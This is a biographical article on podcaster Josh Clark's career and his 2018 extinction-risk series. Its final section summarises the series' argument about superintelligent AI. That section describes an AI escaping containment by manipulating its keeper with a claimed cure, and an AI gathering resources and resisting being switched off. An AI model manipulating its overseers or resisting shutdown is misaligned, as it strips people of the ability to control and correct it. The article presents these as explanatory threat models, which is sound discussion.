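# Josh Clark's career: HowStuffWorks, Stuff You Should Know and The End of the World

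## From student and journalist to podcast host, up to summer 2008

Josh Clark is an American writer and podcaster. Since April 2008 he has hosted Stuff You Should Know, a general-interest podcast that began at the explanatory website HowStuffWorks, and since that summer he has shared the job with Chuck Bryant, another of the site's writers. His place in the public discussion of AI risk comes from a side project. In 2018 he released The End of the World with Josh Clark, a ten-episode solo series on human extinction that counts artificial intelligence among the main dangers. (The designer Josh Clark, of the firm Big Medium, also speaks about AI. He is a different man, though some listing sites confuse the two.)

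An existential risk is a danger that could end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. Clark used a narrower working definition when he described the coming series to his hometown newspaper, speaking only of catastrophes that "could wipe out humanity as a whole" (Schneider, 2018, *Toledo native, podcast host Clark knows his "Stuff"*).

Clark is not an AI researcher, and his career matters here mostly because he already had listeners, who had come for episodes on subjects like ketchup and tickling. In January 2019, Radio Online's *Landmark One Billion Downloads for iHeartPodcast* (2019) reported that Stuff You Should Know had become the first podcast to pass one billion downloads. A download is one delivery of an episode's audio file to a device, so the figure doesn't show how many people listened, or whether they played the file. Averaged over the roughly one thousand episodes then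 available, it is somewhat under a million downloads per episode. Clark therefore had a very large audience when he turned to the subject of extinction, although the figure is for Stuff You Should Know and not for The End of the World.

### Toledo, Georgia and the weekly papers

Clark lived in south Toledo, Ohio, until he was 14. Around 1990, just after St. John's Jesuit, a high school there, had accepted him, his family moved to Marietta, Georgia, outside Atlanta. He graduated from Sprayberry High School, according to Rankin (2010), in *Atlanta duo's podcast in top 10 on iTunes*, a newspaper profile that is one of the fullest accounts of his early working life.

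Clark has said that he wanted to write from childhood. *Josh Clark*, his author page at his former employer HowStuffWorks, traces the ambition to a third-grade teacher who told him that one of his short stories was "kind of good". He majored in history at the University of Georgia and also studied anthropology, as he recalled in The Great Discontent's *Josh Clark and Chuck Bryant*, a joint interview the two hosts gave when Stuff You Should Know was almost seven years old. In a 2016 interview, *How Does Josh Clark Work?*, he named history among the subjects he most enjoyed covering, because the events are fixed even as people keep investigating them, and because he kept finding connections between different parts of it.

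It is less clear whether he took a degree. Rankin calls both hosts graduates of the university. The University of Georgia's alumni interview, *Chuck Bryant and Josh Clark*, puts "ABJ '95", a bachelor's degree in journalism, after Bryant's name. After Clark's name it has only "M '00", and M alone isn't the usual abbreviation for a bachelor's degree in history or any other subject. Clark's author biography at HuffPost says only that he "attended" the university and studied there. A newspaper reporter could easily have written "graduates" of two men who both went to Georgia, so it is safe to say only that Clark studied there and that the university associates him with the year 2000.

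He then went into journalism. According to the HuffPost biography, he worked as a writer and editor at weekly newspapers, which it doesn't name. Clark was the founding editor of The Washboard Weekly, which Rankin describes as an edgy tabloid in Johnson City, Tennessee. It folded because it couldn't sell enough advertising. The two accounts are consistent, but only Rankin gives the paper's title and town. Neither account dates the paper, which existed sometime between Clark's time at university and the summer of 2007.

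### A staff writer at HowStuffWorks

HowStuffWorks hired Clark as a staff writer in July 2007. The year comes from Clark and the month from Rankin. Bryant joined about a month later, also as a staff writer.

The site was nine years old by then. Marshall Brain, who taught at North Carolina State University, had started it as a hobby in 1998, writing explanations at his kitchen table and posting them online. According to Clark in the 2016 interview, Brain had an engineer's mind and began with obvious machines such as air conditioners, but soon moved on to black holes and diamonds. Some advertising income paid for other writers, and the range of subjects widened. The Convex Group, an Atlanta investment firm, bought the business in 2002 and still owned it when Clark arrived, though within months it agreed to sell to Discovery Communications.

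Clark described the HowStuffWorks he joined as a repository of "literally tens of thousands" of articles. The site aimed to explain difficult ideas so that anyone who wanted to understand them could. Jonathan Strickland, a fellow staff writer who later hosted the company's technology podcast, TechStuff, described the routine in an episode on the company's history, *The HowStuffWorks Story Part Two* (Strickland, 2017). Writers researched a subject, submitted an article, revised it in response to edits and submitted it again, and nobody expected them to perform. Clark's beat was a section of "questions of the day", while Bryant wrote a lot of adventure articles because, Clark joked, Bryant looked like an adventurous guy.

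Clark's author page gives a fair idea of the range:

- One article asks whether swallowed gum really stays in the body for seven years.
- Another explains blushing, which comes from the same bodily system as the fight-or-flight response, and wonders whether it works as a kind of wordless apology.
- A third takes up altruism, and why people help others even when they know it will hurt them. Its suggestion is that altruism and selfishness may lie closer together than they look.

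HowStuffWorks lists these pieces without dates, but Clark probably wrote the ones on altruism and blushing in his first year on the job. The podcast covered altruism in April 2008 and blushing that July. Its hosts were then working from articles already on the site, so those episodes probably drew on his.

Clark also wrote an article on mass extinction. It opens with the claim, credited to population ecologists, that the Earth is long overdue for one, and discusses what we may learn about our own future from the fossil record. The article is thin evidence that he was already preoccupied with the subject of his 2018 series, because staff writers on a question-a-day section cover many topics, and his others included carpet production, car leases, abandoned mine shafts and whether toads cause warts. His job was to learn other people's subjects quickly and explain them to strangers, a skill he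 would later need for existential risk.

### Turning articles into audio

Conal Byrne, who ran the site, came up with the idea of making podcasts. In every version Clark has told, Byrne reasoned that HowStuffWorks had a great deal of well-researched writing, that most people don't spend their time reading articles on the web, and that audio might reach some of those who don't. Strickland recalled that Byrne also thought the company was coming late to podcasting. National Public Radio had been putting out podcasts since 2005.

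The company didn't expect to earn anything from the experiment. Strickland calls the first shows a brand extension and, in effect, a marketing expense, since the company paid to host the audio files and had no plan to sell advertising on them. The hosts were supposed to send listeners to the website, which was awkward in 2008 because few people had smartphones and most listeners had to remember the suggestion until they were next at a computer.

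As Clark tells it, Byrne asked who on the staff might be excited to host a podcast, and the head of audio or video replied that they had nobody. So the job went to the writers and editors. Clark remembers overhearing the phrase "low hanging fruit" as the explanation. Byrne approached him and Jeri Rowland, who became the show's producer, and told them to give it a shot.

On paper, Clark was an odd choice to host a podcast. He told The Great Discontent that he had heard of podcasts but had never listened to one. He has since argued that the show succeeded because the stakes were low. The company had put so little into it, he said, that there was no real way to fail, and nobody was watching closely while he and Rowland worked out what they were doing. He is a successful man looking back on his luck, which may color his account, but Strickland's description of the budget supports it.

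### The first episodes

Stuff You Should Know, which Clark had named, appeared on 17 April 2008. Strickland says the company released three episodes at once, "How Grassoline Works", "How Lame Ducks Work" and "How Altruism Works", so that a new listener would have more than one to play. According to its official page, Stuff You Should Know's *How Grassoline Works* (2008), the first episode is five minutes long and is about whether switchgrass could become a fuel for cars.

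The policy was to keep episodes to five minutes, because Clark and his colleagues had understood from iTunes, then the main place to find podcasts, that people wanted them very short. Most of the early episodes ran under ten minutes. The shortest of 2008, on evolution in isolation, lasted four minutes, and the year's average was only 11, even including the longer episodes that came later. Five minutes leaves little room for more than a spoken summary of an article, and Clark describes the early format in similar terms, as taking an article from the site and talking about it.

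In The Pitch's *Stuff You Should Know's Josh Clark talks the podcast's history* (2017), Clark said that he had a "weird, almost hostile, aggressive persona" in the earliest episodes, and that it baffled him as much as anyone when he listened again. Strickland hears a milder fault in the company's first recordings generally, a hesitancy about how to talk to an audience that isn't in the room. Very few of the people making them had any background in performance.

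Rankin and Strickland disagree about whether Stuff You Should Know was the company's first podcast. Rankin says it was the second, after BrainStuff, which he says Marshall Brain recorded in 2007. Strickland puts Stuff You Should Know first and dates the opening episode of BrainStuff to 4 July 2008. Strickland worked at the company and was going through its shows one by one with their release dates, so he is probably right about the order of publication, though Brain may have recorded BrainStuff earlier.

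Accounts also differ on whether Clark began as a solo host. He was the only permanent host for the first three months, but the people closest to the show remember him having a changing series of co-hosts. Some summaries wrongly say he hosted alone. Rankin reports one co-host one week and another the next. The show's website mentions a handful of people Clark tested with, and Clark has said that some of his early editors took a turn. Strickland names two of them: Chris Pollette, an editor who moved on to co-host TechStuff that June, and a colleague called Candace.

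### Bryant takes the second seat

Bryant had taken a less direct route to HowStuffWorks than Clark. He grew up near Atlanta, spent four years in Los Angeles trying to become a screenwriter, wrote six screenplays that nobody bought, and returned home. He then did marketing for a company that made software for chicken farms, and losing that job led him to the website. In his first week, he told his wife about another writer there he seemed to have a lot in common with.

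The two men sat on either side of a shared wall. Clark told the University of Georgia that they used to do "the prairie dog thing", popping up over it to tell each other interesting facts they had just learned. These exchanges were much like the podcast, though they took place some months before anyone had thought of making one.

Bryant's turn in the rotation came on 13 May 2008, with the show's seventh episode, "Why Does Toothpaste Make Orange Juice Taste So Bad?" On 15 July, in "Why Do People Blush?", Clark announced that he and Bryant would be the permanent hosts, and the other co-hosts dropped out. Clark told Rankin that "it was magic after that". Bryant has said he always wondered why nobody had paired them from the start, since they were already friends in the office and used to talking to each other.

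Clark jokingly made up a story in an interview that he and Bryant knew they would click because they came to work on the same day in jean jackets with the Van Halen logo drawn on in marker. The interviewer believed him and the story spread online, so the pair had to retract it in The Great Discontent. Clark said he had learned that he has to watch what he says.

They settled into a method that Clark, speaking to Strickland in 2017, still described as basically the original model. The two agreed on an article from the site, which gave the episode its structure. Each then did his own further research, and they did not discuss the subject again until they recorded, so listeners heard them telling each other what they had found out.

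Clark and Bryant are more accurately called the show's co-hosts than its co-founders. Bryant first appeared 26 days after the launch and took the job permanently 89 days after it. By then the show had a name, a producer, a format and a run of episodes, none of which he had supplied. "Founder" fits Clark better, since he named the show and was there from the first recording, but he usually qualifies this himself. He told Strickland that the show was Byrne's brainchild. Byrne had the idea and the authority to try it, Clark and Rowland made the show, and Bryant joined while it was still a five-minute experiment that hardly anyone at the company was paying attention to.

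## The show's growth and its changes of owner, 2008 to 2018

When Bryant became permanent co-host in July 2008, episodes of Stuff You Should Know were still a few minutes long. Ten years later they usually ran for 45 to 60 minutes and came out twice a week. The company behind the show repeatedly changed owners during that time, but the way the hosts made an episode changed much less.

### How Clark and Bryant make an episode

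Clark and Bryant normally start from a HowStuffWorks article, as they did in 2008. They research the subject separately for a few days and save their findings for the recording. Schneider, who interviewed them in early 2018, reports that they occasionally emailed each other about a related topic to make sure it got enough time. They have no script and don't rehearse, and their producer, Jeri Rowland, edits very little of what they record.

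At two episodes a week, each man has to study roughly a hundred new subjects a year. Clark described the pair to Schneider as both "professional researchers" and dilettantes who study one topic and jump to the next. They covered customs in 2010 and again in 2016, and Bryant admitted afterwards that they hadn't realized they were repeating themselves.

Neither host poses as an expert, and Clark thinks this has helped the show. "People like to take experts down a peg as a pastime," he told Schneider, and he said listeners find two non-experts more approachable. He says he and Bryant simply did the research and share what they found with anyone who wants to listen. That is a reason to enjoy the show, but it doesn't show whether a given episode is accurate.

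The method offers some protection against mistakes. An editor had normally worked on the article the hosts started from. Because the hosts research separately, one may have read something that contradicts the other and can bring it up while they are recording. But if the article is wrong, both may repeat the mistake, and two laymen can easily miss an error that a specialist would catch. Without a script, nobody can check the wording in advance, and with so little editing, a slip of the tongue will probably stay in. Schneider mentions no fact-checker or outside reviewer.

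Some corrections came from the audience. In November 2008, at the end of an episode on Einstein's brain, the hosts introduced a segment called "Correction Time", which by January had become the more general "Listener Mail". They have also returned to old subjects. In July 2018, for example, they updated a decade-old episode on recycling. These corrections reach only people who hear the later episode. That matters little for ketchup or tickling, but more for a disputed scientific question, where a few days' reading may not be enough to tell which experts hold views that few of their colleagues share.

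### The audience

According to Schneider, the show reached first place on the iTunes podcast chart soon after Bryant joined and stayed in the top ten for the whole decade. Schneider gives no exact date for when it reached first place. The chart ranks podcasts against each other and doesn't measure audience size, and the show had far fewer competitors in 2008.

Clark and Bryant released their 1,000th episode on 26 October 2017, as part of a two-part special on *The Simpsons*. The following March, Schneider put the audience at more than a million downloads a week, which was true but almost certainly far too low. In October 2018 the show's new owner, the radio company iHeartMedia, reported more than 900 million downloads over 1,100 episodes (*iHeartRadio and HowStuffWorks Announce New iHeartRadio Original Podcast*, 2018). That averages about 1.6 million a week over the ten and a half years since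 the launch, and the early weeks must have been well below the average. In January 2019 the company put the rate at 30 million a month, or roughly seven million a week (*The iHeartPodcast Network's Iconic "Stuff You Should Know" Podcast Becomes the First*, 2019). Schneider may have repeated an outdated figure.

The company also seems to have used an outdated figure. In September 2018, iHeartMedia announced that the show had passed 500 million downloads "this year", but a month later it gave the total as 900 million. Even at 30 million a month, adding the other 400 million would have taken more than a year. The two totals may instead have been counted in different ways. The later figures are consistent with each other, since going from 900 million in mid-October to a billion in January would take a little over 30 million downloads a month.

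Dividing 900 million downloads by 1,100 episodes gives an average of roughly 820,000 per episode. This doesn't estimate how many people heard a typical episode, because the total combines five-minute episodes from 2008 that had been available for ten years with hour-long ones that had been out for a week. The average also doesn't measure how many regular listeners the show had, or how many would follow Clark to a podcast about a much grimmer subject.

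Clark believes that Stuff You Should Know was the first podcast to reach a billion downloads. iHeartMedia stated this as a fact, but on *Cosmic Queries*, part of the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson's program StarTalk, Clark said only that they were the first "from what we understand". He was probably right, or close to it, but his caution is sensible because podcasting has no central record of lifetime downloads, and iHeartMedia named no outside firm that had checked the claim.

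He also told Tyson that he thought these listeners were people who leave college, realize they rather liked learning, and want to continue.

Listeners' lending is a better sign of their loyalty than any download count. After an episode on microlending in 2009, the hosts began encouraging listeners to make small loans through the website Kiva. The show's lending team had lent $150,000 by the middle of 2010 and more than $2.75 million by November 2014. The total overstates how much of their own money listeners put in, because Kiva's lenders can lend the same money again once a borrower repays it. Still, many people acted on the hosts' suggestion, which is relevant because Clark would later ask his audience to do something about human extinction.

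### Television, tours and awards

Discovery Communications then owned both HowStuffWorks and the Science Channel, which began broadcasting a half-hour comedy called *Stuff You Should Know* in January 2013. Clark and Bryant played versions of themselves in a fictional office, alongside a supporting cast. Each story tied in with the topic of the podcast they were recording, and guests included Tyson and the comedian Sarah Silverman. *Entertainment Weekly* put the program seventh on its list of things to enjoy that week, but the ratings were poor, and the channel cancelled it after one season of a pilot and ten episodes.

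Clark also made a solo comic video series, *Don't Be Dumb*, for the show's YouTube channel. He explained topics in a tweed jacket and bow tie, with deliberately stilted language and awkward gestures. Apart from giving him experience presenting alone, the series did little to prepare him for The End of the World.

Live shows lasted much longer than the television series. The hosts had already appeared at festivals such as South by Southwest, and in 2014 they toured Canada on what they called a world tour. By October 2018 they had also performed in the United States, the United Kingdom, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand, according to iHeartMedia.

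The show's main prizes were Webby Awards, which honor work on the internet. It won the People's Voice Webby, which is decided by public vote, every year from 2014 to 2017. The Academy of Podcasters gave it the society and culture award in 2017. In January 2019 it won best curiosity podcast at the first iHeartRadio Podcast Awards, run by the company that by then owned the show.

### From Discovery to iHeartMedia

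Discovery agreed to buy HowStuffWorks in October 2007, about three months after the site hired Clark and six months before the podcast began. Discovery didn't disclose the price, but executives familiar with the deal put it at about $250 million in cash, according to NextTV's *Discovery To Buy HowStuffWorks*.

In April 2014 Discovery agreed to sell the business for $45 million to Blucora, a company near Seattle that owned the search business InfoSpace and the tax software TaxACT. CBS News' *Discovery takes big loss on HowStuffWorks sale* noted that this was 82 percent less than the $250 million Discovery had paid in 2007. That comparison may be too harsh, because NextTV reported that the 2007 price also covered a consumer review site, a database of digital maps and a medical education business, which Blucora may not have received.

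In 2014, CBS News described HowStuffWorks as a publisher of articles and videos. The podcast was six years old by then and had already topped the iTunes chart, but people still thought of the website as the business.

Blucora put HowStuffWorks into its InfoSpace unit, as the trade report *Blucora Completes HowStuffWorks Buy* noted. Two years later Blucora decided to concentrate on financial services. In July 2016 Blucora (2016) announced that it would sell InfoSpace to OpenMail, a marketing technology company. Its chief executive called InfoSpace "a non-core asset". Blucora completed the sale, which included HowStuffWorks, that August for $45 million in cash, the same amount it had paid for HowStuffWorks alone. OpenMail later renamed itself System1.

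The podcasts separated from System1 a year later. On 31 August 2017, HowStuffWorks (2017) announced that it was becoming an independent company with $15 million from investors led by the Raine Group, a merchant bank. System1 remained an investor, according to the business news site Hypepotamus. Conal Byrne, who had come up with the idea for the podcasts and later left the company, returned as its president. The company had 14 podcast brands, with 375 million downloads over the previous year.

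System1 kept the website, so the podcast business, which took the name Stuff Media, no longer owned the articles that its best-known show had read from when it began. This seems to have made little difference to Clark and Bryant, since Schneider found the following March that they still took most of their topics from the site.

Stuff Media was independent for only about a year. On 13 September 2018 iHeartMedia announced that it had agreed to buy the company, including the HowStuffWorks podcasting business and a range of other shows. By then Stuff Media had more than 30 podcast brands and over 10,000 episodes, with 61 million downloads and streams a month. (A subheading in TheWrap's *iHeartMedia Acquires Podcast Producer Stuff Media for $55 Million* turned these into 61 million monthly listeners, a good example of how easily a download becomes a person.)

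The $55 million price came from a source who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. iHeartMedia did not confirm it, according to *iHeartMedia buys Atlanta podcasting leaders Stuff Media for reported $55 million* (Ho, 2018). If the figure is right, the podcasts alone were worth $10 million more in 2018 than the podcasts and website together were in 2014.

The buyer, iHeartMedia, had filed for bankruptcy in March with debts of around $20 billion, so a bankruptcy judge had to approve the purchase. Approval apparently took no more than a few weeks, because the company's *Form 10-K*, its annual report to the US securities regulator, dates the acquisition to September. iHeartMedia owned about 850 radio stations and planned to start putting podcasts on them. Darren Davis, who ran its digital operations, told Ho that adding this reach to shows that were already popular was "like pouring gas on the fire".

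*The New York Times Magazine wants to send you on an audio* (2018), an issue of the industry newsletter Hot Pod published by Nieman Lab, judged the purchase good for iHeartMedia, which had produced podcasts of its own with mixed results, but was less enthusiastic about the deal for Stuff Media. It called the price "a little flat" and said a year was a very short time between going independent and selling. It suggested that either the managers had doubts about their prospects as an independent company or a quick sale had been the plan from the start.

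As far as the public record shows, little changed for the hosts. iHeartMedia promised that the podcasts would keep their names and stay in Atlanta, and Ho reported that the staff of 50, most of whom worked in Atlanta's Ponce City Market building, would remain in their office. Neither iHeartMedia nor Ho described Clark's and Bryant's contracts or said whether they received a share of the money. Byrne became head of iHeartMedia's whole podcast division and continued to run the Atlanta studio, so the hosts still worked under him.

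iHeartMedia, the new owner, announced Clark's next project, The End of the World, as an iHeartRadio Original on 17 October 2018, five weeks after it announced the purchase. Clark had been working on the series since about early 2017, when HowStuffWorks still belonged to System1.

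## How Clark came to make a series on human extinction, 2017 to 2018

In March 2018 Clark told Schneider that he would release a solo podcast called X Risks that spring. Its subjects would include artificial intelligence, nanotechnology, experiments with viruses, and particle physics experiments that might conceivably create microscopic black holes. In a later email he said it had been difficult to spend the past year immersed in something so dark. That puts his start at about early 2017, so the project was already far along when iHeartMedia later put its name on it.

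The podcast missed its spring release date by several months. iHeartMedia announced it in October under a new title, The End of the World, with the first three episodes due on 7 November. The company did not explain the delay or the new title. Somebody may have wanted a plainer name, since "X-risk", researchers' shorthand for existential risk, means little to anyone else. The third episode kept the old title.

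### What drew him in

Clark described his first interest in the subject only in general terms. Brooklyn Paper's *Doomsday talk*, an interview he gave before a live version of the series, probably in January 2019, quotes him as saying he was "just intellectually attracted to these ideas" at the start. He named no book, article or conversation that prompted his interest. iHeartMedia's announcement doesn't say what prompted it either. Nor does the introduction to his 2019 interview with Go Green Radio, an environmental program, though much of that introduction repeats the announcement.

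Earlier episodes of Stuff You Should Know may partly explain how Clark came to the subject. In 2015 he and Bryant covered the Wow! signal (a 1977 radio burst that some people hoped came from aliens), Earth-like planets, the 1983 debate over nuclear winter, and Carl Sagan. In 2016 they covered futurology and gene editing.

The closest match is an episode of 13 December 2016, "Will We Find Evidence of Aliens by Their Engineering Projects?" According to a 2021 rerun in Stuff You Should Know's *Selects*, it is about the physicist Freeman Dyson's 1960 suggestion that people hunting for alien life should look for enormous structures built around stars to collect their energy. That suggestion leads to the question of why astronomers haven't found any, which is roughly where The End of the World begins. The timing also fits, since Clark seems to have started work on the series within a few months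 of the episode.

I wouldn't be the only reader tempted to make too much of this.

 The show put out 105 episodes in 2016, though, and the one after Dyson's megastructures was about porta-potties.

### The debt to Nick Bostrom

Clark told Neil deGrasse Tyson on StarTalk that the series was "largely based on the work of a guy named Nick Bostrom", the philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. According to Clark, Bostrom had been warning people about existential risks for 20 years and had largely supplied the modern understanding of what they are and why they differ from other dangers.

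Clark interviewed Bostrom about three times. The third time, Bostrom's assistant mentioned that Bostrom put every media request through a cost-benefit analysis. Clark was pleased to have passed it three times, but then guessed that Bostrom kept agreeing to discuss the same thing because he could reach more people through him. Clark said the thought "brought me back down to size".

This is only Clark's guess, but it is a sensible one, because Bostrom thinks too few people worry about extinction and Clark's other podcast gets millions of downloads a week. The arrangement suited both men, but it also means that The End of the World is better understood as a popular account of Bostrom's ideas than as an independent check on them.

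### A change of mind

Clark changed his mind while making the series. In March 2018 he told Schneider that accidental extinction was "kind of funny in a cosmic way", like shooting yourself in the foot while twirling a six-shooter. In iHeartMedia's announcement that October, he said he had concluded that humans were "in real danger of going extinct by our own hand soon". He hoped listeners would come to see this too and start to do something about it. He used guns as a comparison again when he spoke to Brooklyn Paper, but no longer as a joke. He said people were releasing loaded guns into the wild without having worked out how to fit a safety.

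Clark told the paper that the turning point was talking to philosophers who work on these problems and realizing that they were serious, which he found "very jarring". He was despondent for a time, and then wanted to "raise the alarm without being alarmist".

The change in Clark seems genuine, even allowing for the drama expected in a press release for a podcast about the apocalypse. Eight months before the release, he had told Schneider that the work was getting to him, and his later account is consistent with that. It is less clear how much his change of mind should persuade anyone else, since it came after more than a year of reading and interviewing people who mostly thought the danger was serious. On StarTalk he gave humanity "a very low chance" of reaching technological maturity safely, but also called himself deeply hopeful. He didn't put a number on that chance or explain how he had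 arrived at it.

### The ten episodes

iHeartMedia planned to release three episodes at once and then one every Wednesday and Friday. In the event there was nothing on the first Friday, and the fourth episode came out a week after the opening three.

The table combines listings from the publisher, including iHeartPodcast Network's *The End Of The World with Josh Clark* (2018), and the podcast directory Pod Engine (2018). Pod Engine's list for the AI episode omits one interviewee, so its lists for other episodes may also be missing a name.

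| Date (2018) | Episode | Listed interviewees |
|---|---|---|
| 7 November | Fermi Paradox | Anders Sandberg and Toby Ord, Oxford philosophers; Seth Shostak, of the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) |
| 7 November | Great Filter | Robin Hanson, economist; Toby Ord; Donald Brownlee, astrobiologist; Phoebe Cohen, paleontologist |
| 7 November | X Risks | Nick Bostrom; Toby Ord; Sebastian Farquhar, Oxford philosopher; Robin Hanson |
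| 14 November | Natural Risks | Robin Hanson; Ian O'Neill, astrophysicist and science writer; Toby Ord |
| 16 November | Artificial Intelligence | Nick Bostrom; David Pearce, philosopher; Sebastian Farquhar |
| 21 November | Biotechnology | Beth Willis; Lynn Klotz |
| 23 November | Physics Experiments | Don Lincoln, Ben Shlaer and Daniel Whiteson, physicists; Eric Johnson, law professor |
| 28 November | Embracing Catastrophe | Nick Bostrom; Toby Ord; Anders Sandberg; Sebastian Farquhar; Eric Johnson |
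| 30 November | End | Toby Ord; Sebastian Farquhar |
| Probably 5 December | Simulation Argument (Epilogue) | Nick Bostrom; Anders Sandberg; Seth Shostak |

That makes 16 people. At least one of the four Oxford philosophers appears in eight of the ten episodes, all except those on biotechnology and physics. Ord appears most often, in six.

The order of the episodes forms an argument. The first two are about why humans seem to be alone in the universe, and the third introduces existential risk. The next four cover the dangers, starting with natural ones. iHeartPodcast Network's *Embracing Catastrophe* then explains that people are so bad at dealing with these dangers because of cognitive biases, an inability to coordinate globally, and a habit of seeing future generations as freeloaders. "End" is about what listeners can do.

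Nanotechnology, which Clark mentioned to Schneider and iHeartMedia mentioned again in October, has no episode of its own, and neither does nuclear war. Clark told Tyson that he had considered covering nuclear war and decided against it, but he didn't give a reason. He had summed up his subject for Schneider as "no more humans", so the most likely reason is that a nuclear war could kill billions of people and still leave survivors.

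### The Fermi paradox and the Great Filter

The Fermi paradox is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who is supposed to have asked over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950 where everybody was. The galaxy is billions of years old and has an enormous number of stars, many with planets that might support life. A civilization that spread from star to star, even slowly, would have had plenty of time to become visible, but astronomers have found no clear sign of one.

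Robin Hanson, a physicist turned economist, proposed that something stops life from getting that far. He called it the Great Filter. A little arithmetic helps here. Suppose there are N planets where life could begin, and that life has to pass through several steps before it spreads into space: the first living cell, complex cells, intelligence, technology, and so on. If the chances of passing each step are p1, p2, p3 and onwards, then the expected number of spreading civilizations is

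N × p1 × p2 × p3 × …

With ten billion suitable planets, an empty sky would be unsurprising only if these chances multiplied to about one in ten billion or less. At least one step must be extremely hard, or several must be fairly hard.

It matters a great deal to humans which step is the hard one. If it was the origin of life, we are already past it and have been very lucky. If it comes after technology, civilizations like ours usually fail, and we should expect to fail too. Clark takes the second possibility seriously. On StarTalk, when the conversation turned to whether giant capybaras might inherit the Earth, he said that if they became as intelligent as humans, they would probably wipe themselves out too. He borrowed Sagan's phrase "technological adolescence" for the period when a species has become powerful but not yet wise.

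In *Natural Risks*, the fourth episode of the iHeartPodcast Network series, Clark concluded that events such as gamma ray bursts are rare and probably won't happen to us. The remaining dangers are the ones people create, and these are new. Once people have mastered the technologies behind them, the danger should fall, and humanity could have billions of years ahead of it. Most of the risk therefore lies in the short period between acquiring these technologies and learning to control them, which would make the coming centuries decisive. The publicity for the series puts this period at about 200 years. If humans are alone in the universe, their extinction would also be the end of intelligent life.

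The Fermi paradox supports less of the series' story than the order of the episodes suggests. The hard step, or filter, may well be behind us. Two of Clark's guests, Sandberg and Ord, together with the engineer Eric Drexler, had argued earlier in 2018 that scientists know so little about the early steps that an empty sky shouldn't surprise anyone. Even if the filter lies ahead, we can't date it from the paradox, so the 200 years must come from a judgment about particular technologies.

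AI also doesn't fit the filter well, because a superintelligence that destroyed its makers could spread through the galaxy itself, and then we might expect to see the machines. That doesn't make AI any less dangerous, but the apparent absence of aliens is little evidence of the danger.

The epilogue offers a stranger answer to the same puzzle, which is that we may be simulated human beings. According to the summary given with iHeartPodcast Network's *The End of the World*, this may be why we see nobody else and why we are in the remarkable position of having to save the future of the species.

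### A different kind of podcast

The series sounds very little like Stuff You Should Know, which is an unscripted conversation between Clark and Bryant. Clark narrates the series alone, between interviews with experts, over an original score credited to Point Lobo. He also had more than a year to learn one subject, compared with the few days he usually had for a Stuff You Should Know topic.

His purpose was much the same as at HowStuffWorks. He told Tyson that academics were writing "really smart papers" about existential risk, but that the papers were dry, full of jargon and hard for outsiders to read. He would "grind the stuff up" and explain it.

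Interviewing specialists should catch some of the errors that two laymen would miss, but not all. On StarTalk, Clark said scientists were starting to think that a gamma ray burst had come close to sterilizing the Earth at the time of the Ordovician extinction. Tyson replied that people had proposed the burst after failing to find any other cause, and that it was plausible. "Oh, is that right?" said Clark. He had already made an episode on natural risks by then, but he still made a speculative idea sound firmer than it was.

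### The episode on artificial intelligence

AI featured heavily in the publicity. The second trailer, released on 24 October, was called "Bill, Elon and Stephen", presumably after Gates, Musk and Hawking, and dealt with why smart people were warning about artificial intelligence. The AI episode followed on 16 November and runs for just under 42 minutes.

iHeartPodcast Network's *Artificial Intelligence* summarizes the argument in two sentences. An AI that can improve itself may grow intelligent beyond any human capacity and escape our control, and a superintelligent AI that we haven't planned for would be extremely bad for humankind. Clark went through the steps on StarTalk, in a program that StarTalk's *Friday, We Prepare for the End of the World* (2019) advertised for 1 February. He warned Tyson that it was hard to get the threat across in a brief sketch, which was why he had given it a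 whole episode. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. **People could build a superintelligence.** Clark said the pieces were going onto the table, though he didn't claim that the machine was close. His evidence was the progress of neural networks, programs that learn from examples, which he said took off in about 2006. (His example, a network that learned to recognize cats from YouTube, actually dates from 2012.)
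2. **A machine that can improve itself could leave human ability far behind.** Each improvement would make it better at finding the next one. Clark pointed to a program that had learned to write code by studying code. That was slender support in 2018, since writing some code is a long way from designing a better version of yourself.
3. **People could not contain it.** Tyson made this point with a story about an AI locked in a box. It tells its keeper that it has found a cure for his mother's disease, but that it can do nothing about it from inside. The keeper opens the box. Clark agreed that any locks people designed would face something smarter than all of them combined.
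4. **Intelligence doesn't guarantee concern for humans.** Clark calls this concern friendliness, a word he took from earlier writers. The mistake, he said, is to assume that it would emerge by itself once a machine became clever enough.
5. **Nobody knows how to build friendliness in.** People can't even agree on a definition of morality. Clark acknowledged that serious AI researchers were working on the problem, but thought they were falling behind the people making machines more capable.

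Clark skipped a step in this short version of the argument, since a machine that doesn't care about people won't necessarily harm them. Bostrom argues that almost any goal gives a sufficiently capable machine a reason to gather resources and to stop anyone from switching it off, and that people are likely to get in the way of both. The machine only has to be indifferent to people, but a StarTalk host and Brooklyn Paper's reporter both described it as hostile. The host joked that the AI would turn on humans after seeing how they treat livestock, and the reporter wrote of robots "enslaving us".

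The fourth step seems to me the strongest.

It requires only that a clever machine might not be kind. The argument depends mostly on the second and third, and whether they hold depends on how real systems behave as they improve.

That makes the choice of guests important. The credits list three interviewees, all described as philosophers: Bostrom, Farquhar, and David Pearce, who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association. Philosophers are well suited to discuss whether intelligence brings benevolence, but less obviously suited to judge how close anyone was in 2018 to a machine that could redesign itself. For the episode on physics experiments, by contrast, Clark interviewed three physicists.

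Clark told Tyson that everybody who thinks about existential risks, "across the board", considers AI probably the biggest. But people who spend their careers on existential risk are a small group who read and influence one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds. Clark could have found support outside that group from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, who had been making a similar case publicly for several years.

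## The book, the show and Clark's statements on AI since 2019

Two months after the series ended, Clark discussed AI at some length on StarTalk, where Neil deGrasse Tyson and his comic co-host, Chuck Nice, were taking listeners' questions. The episode also covered black holes, giant ants and how to break into a hardware store after the apocalypse. The first listener asked what the biggest existential risk was, and the answer took up most of the opening segment.

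Clark said that it was probably AI. When Tyson asked whether he agreed with the experts he had spoken to, Clark said, "They've convinced me," and added that the case had grown stronger the more he looked into it.

Clark's main complaint was that people were "doing really well" at making AI more capable but "terribly" at friendliness, or getting it to care about people. He didn't measure the gap, and doing so would have been hard. Researchers can score a machine's ability to recognize pictures or write code, but they have no comparable score for whether a machine smarter than the people testing it would treat them well.

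Some prominent researchers still think the gap is dangerous. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has said that superintelligence may come sooner than he once thought and that nobody yet knows how to control it.

### Asteroids, boxes and odds

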